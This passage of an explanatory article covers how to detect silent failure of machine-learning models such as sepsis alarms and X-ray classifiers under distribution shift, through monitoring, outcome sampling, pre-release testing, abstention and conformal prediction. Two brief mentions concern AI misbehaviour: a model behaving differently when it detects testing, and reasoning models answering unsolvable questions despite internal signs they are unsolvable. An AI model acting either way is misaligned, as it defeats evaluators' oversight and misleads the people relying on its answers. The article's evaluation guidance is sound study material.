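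D3M was less reliable with small batches. On a public heart disease data set, where the model was known to perform worse at other hospitals, D3M detected the problem in 69% of tests with batches of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. The best competing method detected it in 98%. On tissue images from a new hospital, however, D3M detected the problem in 99% of tests with 50 images.

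D3M can also miss real deterioration in theory. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the greatest disagreement is no larger on the new data than on the old, an idealised version of D3M detects real deterioration only about as often as it raises false alarms, even with unlimited new cases. The disagreement could fail to grow if all the alternative models make the same mistake.

### Recreating the change on old cases

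An alarm from D3M doesn't show what went wrong or how much accuracy the model has lost. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the loss by recreating the new conditions on old cases whose right answers are known.

Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the people from faults in the data. Their main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If customers really listen less, more of them will cancel. If a software fault replaces their listening records with zeros, the model receives similar inputs, but the customers are as loyal as before. They compared two existing methods, one that assumes the people have changed and one that assumes the data are faulty. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines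 the share of cancellations caught with the share of warnings that were right.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the people changed | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records lost for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed was more accurate than either.

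Their own method handles the two changes separately. Suppose a fault has removed the ages of 60% of a hospital's new patients, and the software fills each gap with a standard value. The engineer deletes 60% of the ages in the old records and fills them in the same way. She then uses data the fault didn't affect to see which kinds of patient have become more common, and gives more weight to old patients of those kinds. She runs the model on the altered records and scores it against the known outcomes. To estimate how much a repair would help, she repeats the test with the ages restored.

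On real data with simulated faults, this method was usually more accurate than the alternatives. When customer data were missing, its estimate of the AUC was off by 5.5 percentage points on average, while assuming no change gave an average error of 15.1 points. It also helped to separate serious faults from harmless ones. In one week, a fault affected a large share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little.

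The method has not been tried in a working hospital or company, and it can fail badly. In week 8 of a simulated twelve-week run, it missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. None of the simulated faults caused the drop. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the previous week, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish, and the true answers took 37 days to arrive.

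### Two worlds with the same inputs

Both methods assume that the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, at least after accounting for known differences. Any method that has no new outcomes to learn from needs an assumption of this kind.

Consider next year at a hospital in two possible worlds, A and B. In both, the hospital receives the same 1,000 patient records, and the alarm rings for the same 100 patients. In world A, the relationship between records and sepsis is the same as before. In world B, a new strain of bacteria causes sepsis more often in patients whose early records look harmless.

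| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 100 patients with an alert | 40 | 40 |
| Sepsis among the 900 patients without one | 18 | 90 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 69% | 31% |

A monitor that doesn't have outcomes can use only the old data, the model, the new records and perhaps some random numbers. These are the same in both worlds, so the monitor must raise an alarm with the same probability in both. If it gives a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it detects the failure in world B only 5% of the time. More records of the same kind or a more sophisticated monitor wouldn't help, because the argument holds for any number of records and any monitor. The swapped cats and dogs described earlier are an extreme case of the same problem.

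In practice, a change in the rule often comes with a change in the inputs, which a monitor may detect. Staff may also hear about the new strain from another hospital. But the only general way to tell the two worlds apart is to find out what happened to some of the patients.

### How many outcomes to collect

A hospital should therefore keep checking a sample of real outcomes as long as it uses the alarm. About 100 confirmed sepsis cases per check is a reasonable minimum for detecting a large drop in the alarm's performance.

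Suppose the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases when the hospital introduced it, and the hospital wants to know if this rate falls to 45%. It reviews 100 new sepsis cases and investigates if the alarm caught 51 or fewer. If the rate is still 60%, the hospital will investigate unnecessarily about 4% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 45%, the check will detect the fall about 90% of the time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 55%, with similar reliability takes far more cases, about 830.

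The first Michigan study had 66 cases per 1,000 admissions. At that rate, finding 100 cases means reviewing about 1,500 admissions, which a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would have after about six weeks. The sample must include patients for whom the alarm never rang, since the missed cases are among them. The reviewers should judge each case without seeing the alarm's scores, and count it as caught only if the alert came before clinicians began to act. Between checks, input tests and D3M can still give earlier warning of some failures.

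### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that raises sepsis alarms as a medical device, under guidance it published in 2022. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their products. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but no general rule requires every manufacturer to keep measuring a model's accuracy after release. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends a plan for such monitoring, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

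The European Union asks for more, and its Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The AI Act adds a similar duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, and requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and report serious incidents. However, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

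Neither the US reporting rules nor the two EU laws set a minimum number of outcomes to check. Incident reports are also a poor way to find missed sepsis cases, because a hospital can report only the failures it has noticed.

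## How to test for silent failure

Patients may already have come to harm by the time a hospital can count the sepsis cases its alarm missed. Evaluating a model before release can find some failures earlier. The six steps are writing down how people will use the model, testing it on whole groups of cases kept out of training, comparing it with a strong baseline, searching for failures, testing the model's own warnings, and reporting every attempt.

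### The intended use

The developers first write down who will use the model, on which cases and for what decision. They also list how those cases differ from the training data. For an X-ray model, the list might include different machines, a different rate of illness, and children. This step comes first because the list determines which data the other steps need. Writing both down before seeing any results also makes it harder to redefine the intended use to suit them.

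A small share of unfamiliar cases can matter. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of familiar cases, 1% of the cases in use are unfamiliar, and it gets half of those wrong. Its true error rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.48%,

but a held-out test will show about 2%. The rise looks minor, yet a fifth of all the errors now come from 1% of the cases. If those cases are children, the model is useless for children.

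The developers would need a random sample of about 7,000 labelled real cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. If they know which cases are unfamiliar, they can test 50 of those separately and expect about 25 errors instead of one.

### Whole groups instead of random rows

Engineers usually pick test cases at random. For a model that reads medical images, this means the same hospitals supply both the training and the test images, so a shortcut such as recognising the hospital goes unnoticed. Leaving one hospital's images out of training and then testing on them exposes the shortcut. For a forecasting model, engineers can leave out the most recent years or the most extreme events, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones.

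The test should include the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. One network's average AUC across the eight findings labelled in both datasets fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. But with the cut-off chosen at NIH, the share of X-rays showing lung edema (fluid in the lungs) that it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one out of 121.

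The same network's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the labels there were cleaner, because five radiologists had agreed on them, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A difference in AUC between hospitals may therefore partly reflect the quality of their labels.

### Strong and crude baselines

Researchers should also run the test on the best existing method, tuned as carefully as the new model, because a weak baseline can make a poor model look good, as it did in most of the fluid-flow articles.

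It also helps to compare the model with a crude baseline, such as a rule that uses only the hospital, the date or the patient's age. If the rule scores nearly as well as the model, the test can't show that the model has learned anything about the disease. In the pneumonia study, a rule that used only the hospital did well on the mixed images.

### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary test cases seldom include rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p shows that, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

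After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. The trials must come from the real conditions of use, and the count starts again whenever the developers change the model.

The same formula applies to groups. If a model works at ten out of ten new hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, no matter how many patients each one supplied. That figure assumes that the ten are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model.

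Testers therefore have to look for failures on purpose, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, relays a comparison with an all-terrain car that has to handle smooth roads (clean, expected data), bumpy roads (faulty data), bad weather (unfamiliar data), and GPS interference (a deliberate attack). Testers can try each condition separately and then combine them. They can also edit one feature at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

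A search for failures can find examples, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in use. Finding none means little unless the testers report what they tried and for how long. To check the search, someone can plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the testers find it.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Some failures will get through, so the next step is to test whether the system can flag individual outputs that may be wrong. The simplest warning uses the confidence score, usually the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds the answer and passes the case to a person. This is called abstention. The share of cases the system still answers is its coverage.

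Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the system withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. Its coverage is 80%, and its error rate on the other 800 answers depends on how many of the 100 errors it withheld.

| Confidence score | Errors withheld | Errors left in 800 answers | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Useful | 70 | 30 | 3.75% |
| Uninformative | 20 | 80 | 10% |

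Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, a graph of the error rate among the answers the system gives against coverage. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the system withholds more answers, whereas an uninformative score leaves it flat at 10%.

Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, called the AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With 1,000 cases, an error in the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the 500th most confident. Their alternative divides the number of errors among the answered cases by all 1,000 cases instead of by the number answered, so an error in the most confident answer counts only twice as much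 as one in the 500th. The change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets.

But a developer may want the extra weight on confident errors, since people are least likely to question those. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps a measure based on the AURC for a similar reason. For a hospital, the error at the coverage it can manage is more useful than either average. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports this error at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

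A system that abstains also needs enough people to handle the cases it hands over. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, which caused some of Waymo's driverless cars to stop in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi writes that the company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed. The failure was not silent, but a backup that can handle occasional problems may be inadequate when one change affects many cases at once.

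### Confidence scores under distribution shift

A threshold that works on familiar cases may not work on others. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers mostly tested warnings either on familiar data or on images of entirely new classes. The team trained classifiers on six image collections and compared more than a dozen scores under several kinds of shift, including blurred or noisy images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes.

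The table shows some of their results for convolutional networks. Each number is an AURC, the error rate among the answered cases averaged over all coverages.

| Confidence score | Tumours, familiar hospitals | Tumours, new hospital | Wildlife, familiar cameras | Wildlife, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 1.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| ConfidNet (a trained add-on estimates the confidence) | 0.5% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
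| DeepGamblers (the network learns when to decline) | 0.4% | 21.8% | 10.1% | 8.9% |

On tumour images, DeepGamblers was the best of the three at familiar hospitals and the worst at a new one. ConfidNet beat the simple probability on tumours but did much worse on wildlife. None of the published methods consistently beat the simple probability across the whole benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues also tried averaging that probability over 50 runs with some units randomly switched off. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best only when the new images were completely different in kind, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

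But the simple probability was far from safe. Its figure for tumours rose from 1.0% to 14.3% at the new hospital, partly because the classifier itself made more mistakes there.

Storing the probabilities with too few digits can also make wrong answers harder to detect. In the usual 32-bit format, the computer rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. For one network on CIFAR-10, the score's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers and 0.86 with 32-bit numbers.

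Later work has improved on the simple probability, but not by much. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) note that one of their networks describes each image with 768 numbers, which the confidence score reduces to one. Small changes in 767 of the 768 directions hardly affect the score. Their method, CANARY, uses some of the lost information by measuring how far an image is from training images of the predicted class, leaving out the directions in which the training images vary most. It then combines this distance with the confidence score.

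They compared 20 methods on five networks, each under 77 kinds of shift. By their main measure, CANARY was at least as good as the simple probability in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift. On one of the stronger networks, CANARY's average AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.8545, compared with 0.8537 for the simple probability. On a weaker network, the averages were 0.8406 and 0.8318. Another distance-based method had an AUC of 0.81 on one network and 0.42 on another, which is worse than guessing. CANARY still can't detect an error when the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

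*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and also reports that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones. In a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift, no score was consistently best.

Medical software often displays a heatmap of the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps reveal errors at a new hospital. The model's confidence score was a better warning, though it still left many false findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by heatmap left a slightly higher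 share of false findings than keeping them all. Adding the heatmap measure to the confidence score helped negligibly at best.

A language model can abstain by producing an answer such as "I don't know" or "this question has no answer". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets that included questions with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that when reasoning models answered an unsolvable problem, their internal activity often indicated that it was unsolvable. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on a current model.

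### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of warning, called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to flag inputs from outside the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods measure something else. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier may call it a dog with high confidence.

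Some methods flag an image as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is low. But a model that classifies cats and dogs should have low confidence on a familiar photograph that contains both, and it may not have low confidence on an unfamiliar photograph, such as one of an aeroplane. Li and colleagues set the thresholds of several such methods so that they accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, the methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 models.

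Other methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. One such method distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

They also examined several proposed remedies:

- Combining many models makes use of their disagreement, but that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
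- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images helped it detect most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for things like its examples. A network given cups and skyscrapers as examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models did better, but even the largest one tested did not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

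Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution is a more direct approach, but it isn't enough, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But 2 is about 7 times as probable under the new distribution as under the old, while −2 is only about 1/400 as probable. Whether an input should be flagged as unfamiliar therefore depends on the new distribution, which can't be determined from the training data.

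The example also helps explain a theoretical limit, which is that no method can always find the best detection rule from training data alone. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the best rule is to flag values above 1, which catches 84% of the unfamiliar ones. If the new mean is −2 instead, the same rule catches 0.1% of them, and the best rule is to flag values below −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to tell which rule is best. Flagging both ends is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't the best rule in either case, and more training data won't change that.

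*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, proves general results about when a method can learn to detect unfamiliar data. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, some method approaches the best achievable result for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. Detection isn't learnable if all combinations are allowed, including those where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Even without overlap, it can be unlearnable, depending on the set of rules from which the method chooses.

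Fang and colleagues' theory also includes cases where detection is learnable, such as some image problems in which the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different methods.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they use a weaker definition of learnability in which, roughly, the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. Both views support testing a detector on the specific differences that the developers listed at the start. One way to test it, used in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), is to set the threshold to give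 5% false alarms on familiar data, then measure how often the detector catches shifted data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 99 labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on and scores each by how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right diagnosis. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is within the limit.

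If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This works for any model, but a poor model will give large sets of little use.

The argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A distribution shift usually breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. If 10% of patients are children, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of adults but only 45% of children and still reach 90% overall.

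Conformal methods can also set the threshold for a failure alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots controlled by neural networks. The conformal guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs in familiar conditions, but it doesn't limit missed failures. It also doesn't apply under a distribution shift, so the researchers had to measure performance there by experiment.

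When only the inputs have changed, weighting the old cases as described earlier can restore the guarantee, provided the weights are right. A hospital would have to estimate them. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), a weighted method fell short of its promised level on one data set with estimated weights but met it with the true weights, which suggests that errors in the estimates caused the shortfall.

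### Reporting, and what no test covers

The final step is to report every attempt, including the models the developers discarded, the hospitals where the model did badly and the thresholds they tried. Readers can then judge how much of the final score came from choosing the best results. If the developers used the test results to improve the model, the new version needs new test cases.

Even a careful evaluation can't cover a shift that nobody thought of. People choose which differences to list, which groups to hold out and where to search, so all three can miss the same shift. Zech and colleagues, for instance, noticed the X-rays with reversed black and white only afterwards. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in use. Monitoring real outcomes after release is therefore still necessary.

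In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents involving AI and other software and counted 53% as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Known checks could have caught many of these failures, but nobody had installed them. The percentage is weak evidence because one independent researcher classified the incidents, and a list of public incidents leaves out failures that nobody discovered.

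### The cost

Such testing is slow and expensive. Data from other hospitals take months to obtain, experts have to label them, and patients may lose the benefit of a good model in the meantime. Few developers could afford to run 3 million realistic trials.

Some of the steps, however, take little work. Writing down the intended use takes a few days. Splitting existing data by hospital or year instead of at random takes almost no extra work if the records include that information, and building a crude baseline takes almost none either. There is little excuse for skipping these steps even when a failure would do little harm.

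Whether to take the steps that require the most work should depend on how much harm a failure could do and whether someone would notice it in time. Bajaj proposes separate limits on failure for critical decisions, services to customers, internal tools and experiments. A program that suggests songs may need only the easy steps, because listeners can skip a bad suggestion. A model that sets the order in which a doctor reads X-rays should also pass tests at several new hospitals, and its developers should measure how well its warnings work there.

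For the most serious risks, adding a separate check on the model's outputs can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose harmful failures must occur less than once in a million cases. If the model completes about 30,000 trials without failing, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If the check catches all of 300 staged failures, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of failures. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million. But this works only if the staged failures resemble real ones, and collecting 300 real failures at a rate of one in 10,000 would take 3 million trials, about as many as testing the model alone.
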